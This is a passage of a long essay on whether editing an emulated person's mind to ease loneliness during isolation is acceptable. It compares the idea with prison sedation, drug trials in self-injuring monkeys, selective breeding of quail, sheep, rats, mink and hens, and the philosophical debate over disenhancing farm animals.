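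Deep sedation doesn't have to meet the last condition, but it needs much greater benefits to justify it. Crutchfield and Redinger consider being conscious a basic liberty, because nobody can live a free life without it, but they don't extend this to being in a particular conscious state. On their view, propofol takes away a basic liberty because it makes a person unconscious, while haloperidol only changes the person's conscious state.

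Suppose a prison wants to give a healthy prisoner a mild sedative for thirty days of isolation. Whether this meets the first condition depends on how one describes the aim. The sedative might be the gentlest way to keep him calm in his cell. But if the aim is to stop him from suffering, the prison could give him company or let him out, without interfering with his mind.

One of Crutchfield and Redinger's own cases supports the second description. Staff at a nursing home know that a resident with dementia gets agitated and attacks people. Preventing this would be a burden, so they wait for the next outburst and inject a sedative. Crutchfield and Redinger call this wrong because prevention would have restricted the resident less. People who plan to isolate someone for a month can foresee the distress just as easily. Finding company for that person would probably be a burden too, but by the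 same reasoning, that wouldn't excuse using a sedative instead.

The other conditions are no easier to meet. A month of planned isolation isn't an emergency, so the prisoner would have to consent. Tranquillisers like diazepam tend to lose their effect and cause dependence when people take them for weeks. They might also keep him calm while isolation went on damaging his mind. A small dose could help someone too panicked to think, but a month of sedation mainly makes a prisoner easier for staff to manage. Crutchfield and Redinger also say that doctors shouldn't manipulate a patient's conscious states more than is needed to prevent harm, and a lonely prisoner may not be a danger to anyone.

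A feeling edit would do better than a sedative in some of these respects, since the emulation could stay alert and might even think more clearly without the distress. Crutchfield and Redinger argue that someone can live freely whether an apple looks red or green to them, and that agitated patients usually didn't choose to be agitated, so a drug that changes such states need not take away a basic liberty. This reasoning is surprisingly favourable to the edit, since people don't usually choose to be lonely either.

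But these examples concern temporary states. An emulation that couldn't miss anyone for a month, or ever again, would have lost more than someone who sees a green apple instead of a red one. Crutchfield and Redinger list forming preferences and associating with others among the abilities a free life requires, and an edit to social need could affect both. The edit would also have to meet the first condition, which is difficult for a keeper who could have provided company.

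### Drug trials in macaques that injure themselves

Experiments on monkeys come closer to testing whether a drug can relieve the effects of living alone. Some captive rhesus macaques bite their own arms and legs, occasionally badly enough to need a vet. Novak and Meyer (2021) report in *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury* that early surveys at three primate centres found a history of self-injury in 11 to 15 per cent of the animals.

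Monkeys separated from other monkeys early in life are more likely to injure themselves. The greatest risk factor is being taken from the mother at birth and raised in a nursery. Monkeys raised by their mothers could also develop self-injury, particularly if they were removed from their social group young. Those that later injured themselves had been separated at 14 months on average, compared with 36 months for those that stayed healthy.

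Tiefenbacher, Fahey and colleagues (2005), in *The efficacy of diazepam treatment for the management of acute wounding episodes*, gave diazepam to eight male monkeys in individual cages and compared each monkey's behaviour on and off the drug. Across the whole group, the drug made no significant difference. Four monkeys bit and wounded themselves significantly less, but the other four tended to wound themselves more.

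The four monkeys that improved on diazepam had spent more years caged alone, so the drug might relieve something that long isolation produces. However, the researchers looked for differences between the groups only after dividing the monkeys by response. With eight animals and many comparisons, some difference could easily turn up by chance. Novak and Meyer report that diazepam is no longer recommended for treating self-injury in monkeys.

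The results for fluoxetine (Prozac) and buspirone, an anxiety drug, are a little more encouraging. In *The effects of fluoxetine and buspirone on self-injurious and stereotypic behavior*, Fontenot, Padgett and colleagues (2005) gave 15 adult male monkeys a placebo for two weeks, then one of the drugs for twelve. Both drugs reduced self-biting during the first eight weeks. Neither had a significant effect on pacing, hair-plucking or head tossing. No monkey stayed on the placebo throughout, so part of the improvement might have happened without the drugs.

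Later results were also mixed. Coble, Martin and Perlman (2010), in *Rate of self-injurious behavior in buspirone-treated rhesus macaques*, found that buspirone did not reduce self-biting or signs of anxiety. *Rhesus monkeys exhibiting spontaneous ritualistic behaviors resembling obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports a better-controlled test of fluoxetine, in which seven monkeys received the drug and a placebo at different times. Fluoxetine reduced the time they spent on repetitive rituals by a third on average, but only three improved by 35 per cent or more.

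At best, these drugs reduced some symptoms in some monkeys. A vet who counted only bites might consider a monkey cured while it still paced its cage all day, much as Zelikowsky's mice stopped attacking but kept freezing. Because the trials measured behaviour, they can't show whether any monkey felt less lonely.

None of them compared a drug with a companion, either. In *Neurocognitive dysfunction and pharmacological intervention using guanfacine in a rhesus macaque model*, the researchers kept all 19 males in single cages for the whole study so that they could give each one its medicine and be sure that any wounds were self-inflicted. These are good experimental reasons, but they meant that the study never tested company as a treatment.

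The closest thing to a comparison comes from Novak and Meyer, who write that changes in how primate centres manage their colonies have lowered the proportion of monkeys with a history of self-injury to between 1 and 5 per cent. This suggests that changing how the animals live can prevent many cases that a vet would otherwise have to medicate. It doesn't show that company works better than fluoxetine, because several things changed at once and preventing a problem isn't the same as curing it.

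*Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory* (2026) describes a monkey called Jude whose self-injury staff could not control. He injured himself more than 50 times in one day, and the laboratory's vets had him put down eleven days after the problem began. The post-mortem found only tiny scabs and a few small bruises. The report mentions a lack of social interaction as a possible cause and argues for finding and correcting the conditions responsible. Jude's biting alarmed people enough that they intervened, though they did so by killing him. A display edit would have left him just as distressed, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

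Researchers have also used diazepam to help monkeys find companions. In *Single-dose Diazepam Administration Improves Pairing Success of Unfamiliar Adult Male Rhesus Macaques*, Kezar, Baker and colleagues gave males a dose when introducing them to a possible cagemate, and more of the introductions succeeded. The drug doesn't help with every method of introduction. When it does, it calms the monkey briefly while he gains a companion who may stay for years.

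### Sedation compared with an edit

Diazepam strengthens the effect of the main inhibitory chemical almost everywhere in the brain, so it can't reduce loneliness without slowing much other brain activity. An edit could be far more precise, perhaps weakening a single connection such as the one from the isolation neurons to the habenula, but the keeper's knowledge of the brain would limit that precision.

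The sedated prisoner is also drowsy, while an edited emulation could stay fully awake. But pausing an emulation is a simpler way to spare it thirty days of loneliness. A paused emulation experiences nothing, and its mind is unchanged when it resumes. Pausing would be objectionable if the emulation wanted to be awake, and it would miss a month of its friends' lives. Still, a keeper who edits an emulation instead of pausing it must have some reason to want it conscious. If the reason is that the emulation enjoys its books, the edit may be for its own good, but if the keeper needs it to work, much of the edit's advantage over sedation goes to the keeper.

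A tranquilliser wears off, so someone has to decide to give it again. Each dose gives the prisoner another chance to refuse and the nurse another chance to object, and if everyone forgets, the prisoner goes back to feeling what he would have felt without the drug. An edited emulation, by contrast, stays altered until someone remembers to change it back. However, a keeper who had saved the original settings could restore them exactly, whereas drugs can leave lasting effects on the body. More than half of Zarzar's 59 patients gained at least 7 per cent of their body weight.

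Inspectors would probably find an edit harder to detect than a drug. Drugged prisoners may slur their words or fall asleep, and prisons keep records of their medication. Zarzar's team could work out that patients had taken 93 per cent of their prescribed doses. An edited emulation might seem alert and cheerful, and an inspector would have to look for the edit in the keeper's files or compare the emulation with an unedited copy. A government could require keepers to preserve the files and an unedited copy. Hatch's difficulties suggest that this wouldn't be enough unless someone also had to publish the results. Prisons had prescription records, but he still couldn't find out how many people they were drugging to keep order.

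The clozapine study suggests that the same drug can benefit both captives and their keepers, since staff suffered fewer assaults and prisoners were isolated less. The diazepam that helped monkeys accept a cagemate also benefited both sides. Both drugs helped to prevent or end isolation. An edit that made isolation tolerable would instead prolong it, because the keeper would have less reason to end it. An exception might be an edit that got an emulation through an unavoidable period alone, for instance while its keeper prepared a companion, and that the keeper then reversed.

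The comparison with prisons fails in some respects. Prisons usually justify isolation as punishment or as protection for other people. An emulation alone in a virtual flat can't assault anyone, so the safety concern that decided *Harper* would seldom apply. A prison doctor also has professional duties to the patient, however hard they are to fulfil, while an engineer working for the emulation's keeper might have none.

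Many of the usual objections to sedation are about its side effects. A good edit might cause no drowsiness or dependence, and might work in every emulation. Anyone who thinks such an edit would still be wrong needs an objection other than the poor results of sedatives, one that applies even when the edit works perfectly.

Drugs also leave the need for company largely in place. A monkey on diazepam is still a social animal, and a sedated prisoner will probably want to see his family when he wakes up. A desire edit would change what the emulation wanted, possibly permanently. Animal breeders have come closer to this by producing animals that react less to confinement from birth.

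## Breeding animals that react less to isolation and confinement

Breeders can weaken a reaction by choosing as parents, in each generation, the animals that show it least. Researchers in France have selectively bred quail and sheep for their reaction to separation from companions, producing in each species one line that reacts strongly and one that reacts weakly. They wanted to know how animals inherit social behaviour and whether breeding could help them cope with modern farms, and they weren't trying to produce animals that could live alone. Still, animals from the weak lines resemble edited emulations in that people have bred them to respond less to being alone.

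### Quail that run less to rejoin their group

*A medium density genetic map and QTL for behavioral and production traits* (Recoquillay, Pitel and colleagues, 2015) describes the test used to select the quail. A chick stands in the middle of a treadmill, with a cage of other quail at one end and a dead end at the other, and researchers measure how far it runs to rejoin the group. The chicks that ran furthest founded a high line, and those that ran least founded a low line.

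*Evidence of Phenotypic and Genetic Relationships between Sociality, Emotional Reactivity and Production* (Recoquillay, Leterrier and colleagues, 2013) compared 19 quail from the high line with 20 from the low line after about fifty generations of breeding. The researchers also left each of 23 of these birds alone in a warm arena with food and water, and measured how far it walked along the walls. The weights below are averages and the other figures are medians.

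| | High line | Low line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance run towards the group in 5 minutes (arbitrary units) | 1,033 | 45.5 |
| Distance walked along the walls in 3 minutes alone | 25 m | 5 m |
| Time spent motionless after being held on the back | 25 s | 18 s |
| Weight at 65 days | 194 g | 239 g |

Walking along the arena walls is a better guide to how the birds respond to isolation than running on the treadmill. A chick on the treadmill can see and hear the group, so the distance it runs reflects how hard it tries to reach it. In the arena, the bird is alone. Earlier research suggested that quail walk along the walls to look for company, so the low line seems to have lost some of its urge to search as well.

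Other differences between the lines make this harder to interpret. Birds that stay motionless for longer after being held on their backs are probably more frightened. The breeders had tried to keep this reaction the same in both lines, but low-line chicks got up slightly sooner. They were also more willing to put their heads out of the cage to inspect a strange object. Perhaps they walked less in the arena because they were less easily frightened, whether or not they missed the group.

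To find out which traits depend on the same genes, the team crossed the two lines and bred from the offspring, producing 912 grandchildren with mixtures of genes from both lines. Traits that depend on the same genes stay together in such a cross, while traits that came together in a line by chance tend to separate. Running on the treadmill and walking alone in the arena mostly separated. The estimate of their genetic correlation was 0.16, where 1 would mean that the same genes affected both in the same way and 0 that the genetic effects on them were unrelated. The standard error was 0.31, so the true figure could be zero or moderately high. Trying to reach visible company and reacting to having none may therefore be partly different traits in quail. The mouse experiments similarly suggested that wanting company and feeling bad without it depend on partly different connections in the brain.

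The low line may not cope better with separation, either. Recoquillay and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers isolated quail and then put them back with familiar or unfamiliar birds. The high line seemed to tolerate this better. Perhaps a bird that is strongly drawn to others settles back in more easily. If the same is true of people, a desire edit could make returning to company harder even if it didn't damage attachment.

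### Sheep that bleat less when separated

The sheep are of the Romane breed and live outdoors on an experimental farm in southern France. Since 2011 the breeders have selected them mainly on how often they bleat when separated from other sheep. In the main test, a lamb enters a pen seven metres long, with three flock-mates behind a grid at the far end. It can see them for thirty seconds before a panel hides them for a minute. The panel is then removed, and an unfamiliar person stands between the lamb and its flock-mates for another minute. Observers count the bleats during each of these two minutes, and also while the lamb spends thirty seconds alone in a corridor. The breeders use the three counts and the records of the lamb's relatives to calculate a selection index, which estimates how strongly the lamb's genes incline it to bleat.

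In *Vocal encoding of heritable sociability prevails over emotions in sheep bleats* (September 2026), Villain, Boissy and colleagues examined how this selection had affected the animals' calls. They tested 174 female lambs, most from the third generation of selection, and chose the 21 with the highest index and the 21 with the lowest. The high-line lambs had longer bleats with a higher dominant frequency (the frequency that carries the most energy). The lines couldn't be reliably told apart by the calls they made while waiting for a treat of barley, so the difference isn't just that the lines inherited different voices.

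In several species, stress makes calls longer and higher-pitched, so the high-line lambs may simply have been more upset. Breeding for frequent calls may also have produced a particular kind of call. To compare these explanations, the team scored each bleat on how closely it resembled those of the high line. They then looked for what predicted the score in lambs from neither line, because testing it on the lambs used to construct it would have been circular.

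A lamb's score rose with its selection index and, among medium and heavy lambs, with how close it stayed to its flock-mates after the minute of isolation. The score had no clear relationship with arousal, which the team judged from how much a lamb moved and how watchful it was while alone. A separate index of how lambs react to people didn't predict the score at all. This makes it less likely that lambs stayed close to their flock-mates simply because they were less afraid of the stranger standing nearby.

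The result weakens the idea that the high-line lambs sound different only because they are more agitated. They could still be more distressed, because a frightened lamb may stand still. Villain and colleagues suggest that the high line may be more stressed in isolation, or keener to get back to the flock, than its movements show. Most of the evidence also comes from the high-line lambs, which gave 322 usable bleats compared with 67 from the low line. Seven of the 21 low-line lambs gave none, so the analysis of calls can't show what those lambs felt.

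### Whether the quiet animals suffer less

Counting bleats is a reasonable way to measure how strongly sheep react to isolation. Atkinson, Doyle and Jongman (2024), in *Temperament Behaviours in Individually Tested Sheep Are Not Related to Behaviours Expressed*, tested 220 Merino lambs alone and in groups of four. The lambs faced a seated stranger and then a startling object, such as an umbrella popping open. Only 11 lambs bleated in either test when they had company, which suggests that lambs bleat because they are alone, not because something else frightens them.

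The low-line Romane lambs also differ from the high line in ways that the breeders didn't directly select. They move around less when separated and stay less close to other sheep. If breeding had only made them quieter, they should be just as eager as the high line to rejoin the flock. They probably want company less, which makes them more like an emulation with a desire edit than one with a display edit. For both the lambs and the emulation, wanting company less doesn't necessarily mean feeling better alone.

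Measuring stress hormones would not necessarily settle this. *Identification of QTLs for behavioral reactivity to social separation and humans* (Hazard, Moreno and colleagues, 2014), an earlier genetic study of the same breed, measured the stress hormone cortisol after shearing but not after isolation. Even a test after isolation might mislead, as it might in rodents. In *Effect of Stressors on the mRNA Expressions of Neurosecretory Protein GL*, week-old chicks gave distress calls throughout three hours alone, but their corticosterone level didn't change.

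Researchers in New York have bred rats in much the same way as the French sheep were bred, and have followed the animals into adulthood. In *Vocal coselection in rat pup ultrasonic vocalizations*, Spence, Aslam and colleagues (2016) describe putting ten-day-old pups alone in a box for two minutes and counting their calls, which are too high for people to hear. By the twentieth generation, pups from the line bred to call more did so over twenty times as often as pups from the line bred to call less.

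As adults, rats from the low line are less anxious than those from the high line, and drugs that reduce anxiety also make pups call less. This is some evidence that breeding changed an emotional state as well as its expression. But low-line rats are also more aggressive as adults and regulate their heart rate differently. Spence and colleagues found no significant difference in how much isolated pups from the two lines moved, reared up or groomed themselves, though they had only 20 litters from these lines and could have missed a small difference.

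A quiet pup might also be just as frightened. *Heightened Fear Memory Retention During Infancy*, a study of a diverse group of rats, found that the number of calls a pup made didn't predict how fearful it was as an adult. It mentions a suggestion that calling may be an active way of coping, because it encourages the mother to fetch the pup. If so, a pup that calls less may be calmer, or it may be doing less to help itself. *Selection on vocal output affects laryngeal morphology in rats* reports that selection also changed the larynx, the organ that makes the sound, in these lines.

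The tests on quail, sheep and rat pups lasted between thirty seconds and five minutes. They don't show whether the low-reacting lines would escape the damage that begins in mice after about two weeks alone, so they don't support a dependence edit.

### Mink that pace less

Farmed mink often pace, circle or nod repeatedly in their cages, and farmers can breed from the ones that do it least. A Danish team led by Svendsen reported in 2007 that this kind of selection could have contradictory effects on welfare, because mink with fewer repetitive movements tended to be more fearful. A mink that doesn't pace in a bare cage probably spends more time lying still. An inspector might take this for contentment, although the animal could be bored or afraid.

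Some mink chew their own fur until bald patches appear. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, separating young mink early and housing them individually makes this more common. It mentions cage enrichment and breeding against fur chewing as alternatives to group housing. A farmer who chooses breeding makes much the same choice as a keeper who edits an emulation instead of finding it company.

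Enriching the cage seems to have broader benefits. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* summarises research in which giving mink objects to handle reduced repetitive movements, tail chewing, physiological stress, fear and boredom. When several signs improve together and nobody has selected on any of them, the animals are more likely to really be better off.

### Hens selected by the cage

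The animal scientist William Muir selected hens on an outcome that is harder to misread, though his hens were crowded rather than isolated. Laying hens in crowded cages sometimes peck each other to death, and farmers usually trim their beaks to limit the damage, but Muir did not. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, he put hens with the same father together in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family according to how the whole group did. A hen that laid well by bullying the others would count against her family.

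*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that annual mortality fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent in five generations of selection, while eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. By then, the selected hens died no more often in groups than hens did in single cages. They also survived hot conditions better, although nobody had selected them for that.

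A breeding company had meanwhile spent about twenty years selecting hens from the same original stock for how well they laid in single cages. When Muir's team compared the lines, the company's hens laid the most eggs when caged alone. But in cages of twelve, 89 per cent had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54 per cent of unselected hens and 20 per cent of Muir's. Selecting hens for their performance alone had apparently made them worse at living together. A keeper who tested an edit only on isolated emulations could make a similar mistake, and wouldn't discover it until the emulations met someone.

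Survival is a more reliable criterion than quietness, because a quiet hen may be unhealthy, but it's still a low standard. Many commercial cages don't let hens dust-bathe, and Muir and colleagues warn that a hen bred not to dust-bathe might still want to. She would also still have parasites, which dust-bathing helps control.

### Selecting on a sign of distress

Breeders can't observe distress directly, so they select on a sign of it, such as bleating or pacing. The sign depends on both how distressed an animal is and how readily it shows distress, so a contented lamb and a miserable but silent one will both score well. Parents can pass on either trait.

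Quantitative genetics has a formula for what happens to a trait that breeders affect only indirectly. In each generation, the expected change in distress is

*i* × *h* × *r* × *σ*

where *i* is how strongly the breeders select on the sign, *h* is the square root of the sign's heritability, *r* is the genetic correlation between the sign and distress, and *σ* is the amount of genetic variation in distress, expressed as a standard deviation. If *r* is 1, distress falls in step with the sign. If it is 0, the breeders can silence a whole flock without making any sheep less distressed. If it is negative, they make things worse, as may have happened to fear in the mink.

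In the quail, the genetic correlation (*r*) between treadmill running and the reaction in the arena was 0.16, so changing running by one genetic standard deviation would be expected to change the reaction by only about a sixth of a genetic standard deviation. Over fifty generations that could still add up to a large difference, and chance may have added to it. Both of these behaviours are visible, but nobody can calculate *r* for distress itself without some way of measuring distress other than the sign.

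The correlation can also change during selection. Spence and colleagues found that randomly bred rat pups that called more also called more loudly, with a correlation of 0.83. In the low line, the correlation was 0.51 and not statistically significant. With only seven and nine litters, this is weak evidence, but it illustrates how selection could turn a good indicator into a poor one.

Selecting on an internal measure, such as a hormone level, does not necessarily help either. Muir and colleagues describe chickens selected for high or low levels of corticosterone in response to social conflict. The lines did not differ in their hormonal response to another kind of stress. In a different experiment, nervous birds that panicked when disturbed returned to a normal heart rate sooner than docile ones, which may have been too frightened to move.

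Some signs are still useful despite these problems. The best evidence that the low-line sheep want less company comes from their movements and their distance from other sheep, because the breeders selected mainly on bleats. Similarly, if the keeper's engineers had developed an edit by watching for an emulation's complaints, inspectors could check a sign the engineers hadn't used, such as whether the emulation would give up a favourite book for an hour with a friend.

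### Breeding compared with editing

Breeding can work fast. The low line of rats differed from randomly bred rats after a single generation of selection, and Muir greatly changed his hens in five. Muir and colleagues report that genetic tests at hatching let a breeder of laying hens complete two generations a year, where one generation used to take two years. An edit to an emulation could take effect as soon as the keeper restarted it. However, a breeder who waits for each generation to grow up has some chance to notice side effects, while a keeper could deploy a harmful edit in thousands of emulations before any of them had lived through a month alone. Muir and colleagues cite a similar worry that faster breeding of dairy cattle carries a greater risk of unwanted effects on welfare.

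Editing an emulated mind could also be more precise than breeding or sedation. Recoquillay and colleagues found 15 regions of the quail genome that seemed to influence social motivation. Breeders change many such regions at once without knowing what each one does.

But a precise edit depends on understanding the relevant circuit, and engineers might not wait for that. They could instead make thousands of copies of an emulation, alter each one at random, run them all in isolation and keep the one that complained least. This would have the same weakness as breeding animals, because there are probably many ways to stop an emulation from complaining, and only some of them make it less lonely. A large search would find whichever alteration reduced complaints the most, and that might well be a display edit that nobody had intended.

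Breeding usually changes other traits too. Some change by chance or because their genes lie close to the selected ones, and an edit would avoid both problems. Others change because they share a mechanism with the selected trait, which would be just as much of a problem for an edit. In the quail cross, genes for running further to rejoin the group tended to be associated with laying eggs earlier. Sheep with a high selection index had bleats that were slightly harder to attribute to the right lamb, which might make it harder for their mothers to recognise them. Lesch, Orozco and colleagues (2020), in *Selection on ultrasonic call rate in neonatal rats affects low frequency*, expected the rat lines to differ as adults in their ultrasonic calls, but instead found a difference in the lower calls that people can hear. These researchers had bred the rats for 57 generations and still guessed wrong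 about their calls, so engineers should be cautious about predicting what else an edit to loneliness would change in a person.

The breeders of the Romane sheep choose which lambs will have offspring, without altering any living animal. A lamb born into the low line has never had a stronger need for company. An edit, by contrast, changes an emulation that already exists, which may remember enjoying other people's company and might object to the change beforehand or regret it afterwards. The closest equivalent of breeding would be to copy people who already like solitude. This avoids altering anyone but raises the non-identity problem, which is the difficulty of saying that a choice harms someone who would not otherwise have existed.

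## The argument over changing animals instead of their housing

Most of the ethical debate about altering captives to suit their conditions concerns hens that hatch blind. In 1985 Ahmed Ali and K. M. Cheng reported that these hens laid more eggs than sighted hens and did each other less damage. Philosophers have since used the example to ask whether it is wrong to improve an animal's welfare by removing one of its capacities, which they call disenhancement. Many of their arguments also apply to the emulation that a keeper wants to run alone for thirty days, but they are often stronger or weaker there because the emulation is a person and company may take few resources to provide.

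### Blind hens in crowded flocks

*The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983) seems to describe the same experiment. The blind hens carried a mutation that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the eye. For two months Ali kept blind and sighted hens in flocks of two sizes, with either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space per bird. He counted their eggs, weighed the feed they took from the trough and scored the damage to their feathers and combs. He also measured the stress hormone corticosterone and the weight of the adrenal glands, which produce it.

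The blind hens laid 12.7 per cent more eggs than sighted hens and each consumed 44.1 grams less feed a day. They interacted less, kept more of their feathers and were less affected by crowding. Ali considered this "circumstantial evidence" that they were under less stress. However, *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports that Ali and Cheng found no physiological sign of a difference in stress in the birds' hormones or glands. Blind birds bred poorly because the males had trouble mating.

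The extra eggs may have little to do with welfare. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007) describes another blind strain, whose hens start laying earlier than usual. In sighted hens, blue-green light reaching the retina delays sexual maturity. A hen without a working retina doesn't experience this delay, so she could lay early regardless of how she felt.

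Evidence that the blind birds are less fearful has a similar weakness. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested 360 birds from Ali's line by holding them on their backs, much as the quail breeders did. Blind birds were harder to put into a motionless state and generally came out of it sooner. They may have been less frightened, partly because they couldn't see the person handling them. But the mutation also disrupts a signalling molecule that the brain may need to produce the motionless state. If so, some of the birds could have been frightened without showing it, like an emulation with a display edit. By ten weeks, the blind females stayed still about as long as sighted birds, and only the blind males got up sooner.

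Two later studies of other blind strains found serious problems. According to Sandøe and colleagues, some of whom worked on these studies, nearly 30 per cent of chicks blind from hatching died in one experiment, compared with 4 per cent of sighted chicks. The blind chicks also weighed less, apparently because they had trouble finding food. Adult blind hens walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into things.

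The blind hens also gathered in groups less often and were less likely to do things at the same time as other hens. Sandøe and colleagues think blindness probably made the hens' need for company harder to satisfy rather than removing it. This would be almost the reverse of a desire edit, since the hens had plenty of company but couldn't take full part in it.

The results may differ because Ali and Cheng's sighted hens pecked each other so badly that the blind hens seemed to fare well by comparison. The mutations may also have different side effects. In the 2026 preprint, blind chicks weighed as much as sighted ones and found food quickly by walking in circles, a behaviour that Sandøe and colleagues regard as a possible sign of poor welfare. An inspector might find an edited emulation's pacing round its flat just as hard to interpret.

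### Rollin and the animal's nature

The American philosopher Bernard Rollin brought the idea of telos into debates about animal welfare. An animal's telos is the set of needs and interests that belong to its nature and whose fulfilment matters to the animal. One might expect someone who thinks that people should respect an animal's telos to oppose changing it. Rollin didn't, and his reasoning goes roughly as follows:

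1. An animal's telos gives it certain interests. Because hens are social, for example, a hen has an interest in company.
2. People who keep an animal should not violate those interests.
3. This duty concerns the interests, and doesn't require anyone to preserve the telos that produces them. In a passage that Sandøe and colleagues quote, Rollin writes: "Telos is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it."
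4. An animal with a different telos has different interests.
5. It is therefore acceptable to change animals' natures if this makes them happier and doesn't harm other animals, people or the environment.

Rollin also proposed a limit, which he called the principle of the conservation of welfare. Under this principle, animals genetically engineered for human use "should be no worse off, in terms of suffering," than "the parent stock was" before the new genetic material was inserted (quoted in Shriver and McConnachie, 2018, *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare*). Ordinary livestock breeding doesn't have to meet this standard, and would sometimes fail it.

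For an emulation, the closest equivalent of the parent stock is the unedited version, but the principle doesn't specify the conditions in which to compare the edited and unedited versions. If the unedited version would also be alone for thirty days, almost any edit that relieved some distress would pass. If it would have company, the edit would have to remove all the extra suffering that isolation causes. The second comparison seems fairer because the keeper is responsible for the isolation. Under the first, a keeper could make a mediocre edit look good by making the conditions worse.

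The principle also covers only suffering. An edit to an emulation's desires that ended its friendships would satisfy the principle as long as the emulation didn't suffer. Rollin thought welfare included the fulfilment of an animal's nature as well as freedom from pain, so he probably wouldn't have considered such an edit harmless. His principle is better understood as a minimum requirement.

### Whether only welfare matters

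In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson named the puzzle about such hens the blind chicken problem. The main theories of animal ethics appear to permit disenhancement if it reduces suffering, yet most people feel it is wrong. Thompson looked for an argument to justify this feeling. As Shriver and McConnachie explain, he found three kinds of critic and thought all of them were mistaken. Some treat disgust as a moral reason in itself, some say disenhancement harms the animal in a way others have overlooked, and some say it violates the integrity of the species.

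Sandøe and colleagues call their version the Blind Hens' Challenge. It is directed at people who believe that only welfare matters, meaning how animals feel. On this view, if blind hens feel better than hens do on current farms, breeding them is an improvement. Anyone who denies that it is an improvement must apparently accept that something other than welfare matters. The veterinary scientist John Webster accepts this. He wrote in 2011 that people should respect "the pigness of a pig", and that a stall in which a pregnant sow can't behave normally is an insult to her telos even if nobody can show that she is distressed.

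Sandøe and colleagues first reply that blind hens probably don't feel better. They recognise that some other alteration might make hens feel better, so they also argue that a change can be an improvement without being the right choice. Cages with perches, nests and dust baths may be the least bad housing now available for hens, but if farmers settle for them, perhaps nobody will develop a free-range system in which few hens die. Someone who cares only about welfare could oppose blind hens for the same reason, but would have to show that a better solution is likely to emerge without blind hens and that using them would hinder it.

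Sandøe and colleagues also use the philosopher R. M. Hare's distinction between everyday moral rules and critical reflection. A rule against disenhancement makes sense in everyday life because quick technical fixes for biological problems usually fail. But if an alteration did improve welfare and nothing better was available, they think anyone who still objected would have to explain why the objection mattered more than the animals' suffering.

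The welfare argument against editing the emulation is stronger than the one against blind hens, because the remedy, company, already exists. If a keeper runs ten emulations at the same speed, each in its own flat, connecting two of the flats might cost almost nothing. A keeper who runs only one would have to pay for a second, which might double the computing bill, and would then be responsible for the companion's welfare too. Either keeper could provide company, and the edit would make them less likely to do so. This objection wouldn't apply to editing an emulation that disliked everyone it could meet.

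Sandøe and colleagues argue that appeals to telos don't explain what is wrong with breeding blind hens. If telos means an animal's actual nature, as it did for Rollin, then sight isn't part of a blind hen's telos and breeding her doesn't disrespect it. If it means the nature of the jungle fowl from which hens descend, she lacks part of her telos, but that need not matter to her or to any other hen. Sandøe and colleagues complain that critics of disenhancement haven't explained why it should matter morally.

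Appealing to rights doesn't help in the case of hens either, because a hen that hatches blind never had sight for the breeder to take away. Sandøe and colleagues accept that blinding a sighted hen would be different, since she would lose a capacity she already had. Editing a running emulation is more like blinding a sighted hen, because the emulation already has the capacity to miss people. A rights theorist could object to removing that capacity, at least without the emulation's agreement. Rollin's fourth step is also less convincing here, because an emulation that wants to see its sister has an interest in seeing her, and removing that interest doesn't satisfy it.

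Disenhancement may be even easier to justify under a theory that defines welfare as getting what one wants than under one based on pleasure. If an alteration stops a hen from wanting something she would have enjoyed, she misses a pleasure, but no want of hers goes unsatisfied. Under a theory that counted only current wants, there would be nothing wrong with leaving an emulation alone after a desire edit. But people also have wants about what they will want. Before the edit, the emulation may strongly want to keep caring whether it sees its friends.

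### The case for modifying farm animals

Shriver and McConnachie argue that gene editing for better welfare would be an improvement on intensive farming. Tens of billions of birds and mammals spend at least part of their lives in intensive confinement, so even a small reduction in each animal's suffering would be large in total. They don't expect the animals to lose much pleasure. People who can't feel pain still enjoy things, and people who can't feel pleasure still suffer, so removing one capacity need not remove the other. This gives some reason to hope that an emulation could stop feeling lonely and still enjoy meeting people.

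They also argue that Tom Regan's theory of animal rights gives gene editing some support, even though the theory forbids raising animals for food. Regan held that if people have to override the rights of one group or another, they should spare the group whose members would end up worse off. Farms kill both modified and unmodified animals, but if the unmodified ones also suffer more, farming them is the greater wrong.

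So far, researchers have mostly tried to change animals' bodies. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2023) says researchers were already producing hornless cattle, heat-tolerant cattle, pigs that resist a devastating virus and chickens that resist bird flu. It describes animals that feel no pain only as a proposal. Shriver has suggested removing the unpleasantness of pain while keeping some of the behaviour that protects an animal from injury. Another proposal would let people switch an animal's pain on when it needed protection and off the rest of the time. An edit to an emulated mind's feelings would work in much the same way if a keeper could turn it off at the end of the thirty days.

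Shriver and McConnachie warn against assuming that modified animals must have worse lives. People are bad at imagining life without a capacity they have. Many blind or quadriplegic people say they are happy, although outsiders expect them to be miserable. People who have always needed company may similarly exaggerate how bad life would be without that need. However, nobody altered these blind or quadriplegic people to make them say they were happy, so an edited emulation's report that it is content would be weaker evidence until someone had ruled out that the edit changed only what it says and not how it feels.

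A more basic difficulty in applying Shriver and McConnachie's argument to the emulation is that it compares modification with current farming. They agree that a switch to plant-based food or meat grown from cells would be even better. They support gene editing because they can't count on either change, and they don't control what people eat. But the keeper does control whether the emulation has company, so the keeper can't defend the edit by saying that the emulation would otherwise suffer alone.

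The argument for editing is stronger when it comes from people who have no control over the isolation. An engineer who had tried and failed to persuade a keeper to provide company might reasonably conclude that an edited emulation would be better off than an unedited one. A keeper might reasonably conclude the same during an unavoidable gap in company.

### Enriching the housing instead

In *For their own good?*, Monsó and Hintze accept that disenhancement could be better than leaving farms as they are. They oppose it because it would prevent animals from ever having a really good life, and they want researchers to work on improving the animals' surroundings instead. Their example is Wilbur, an imaginary pig edited as an embryo so that he can never feel pain, fear, boredom, grief or anything else unpleasant. They assume he still notices injuries and learns to avoid them.

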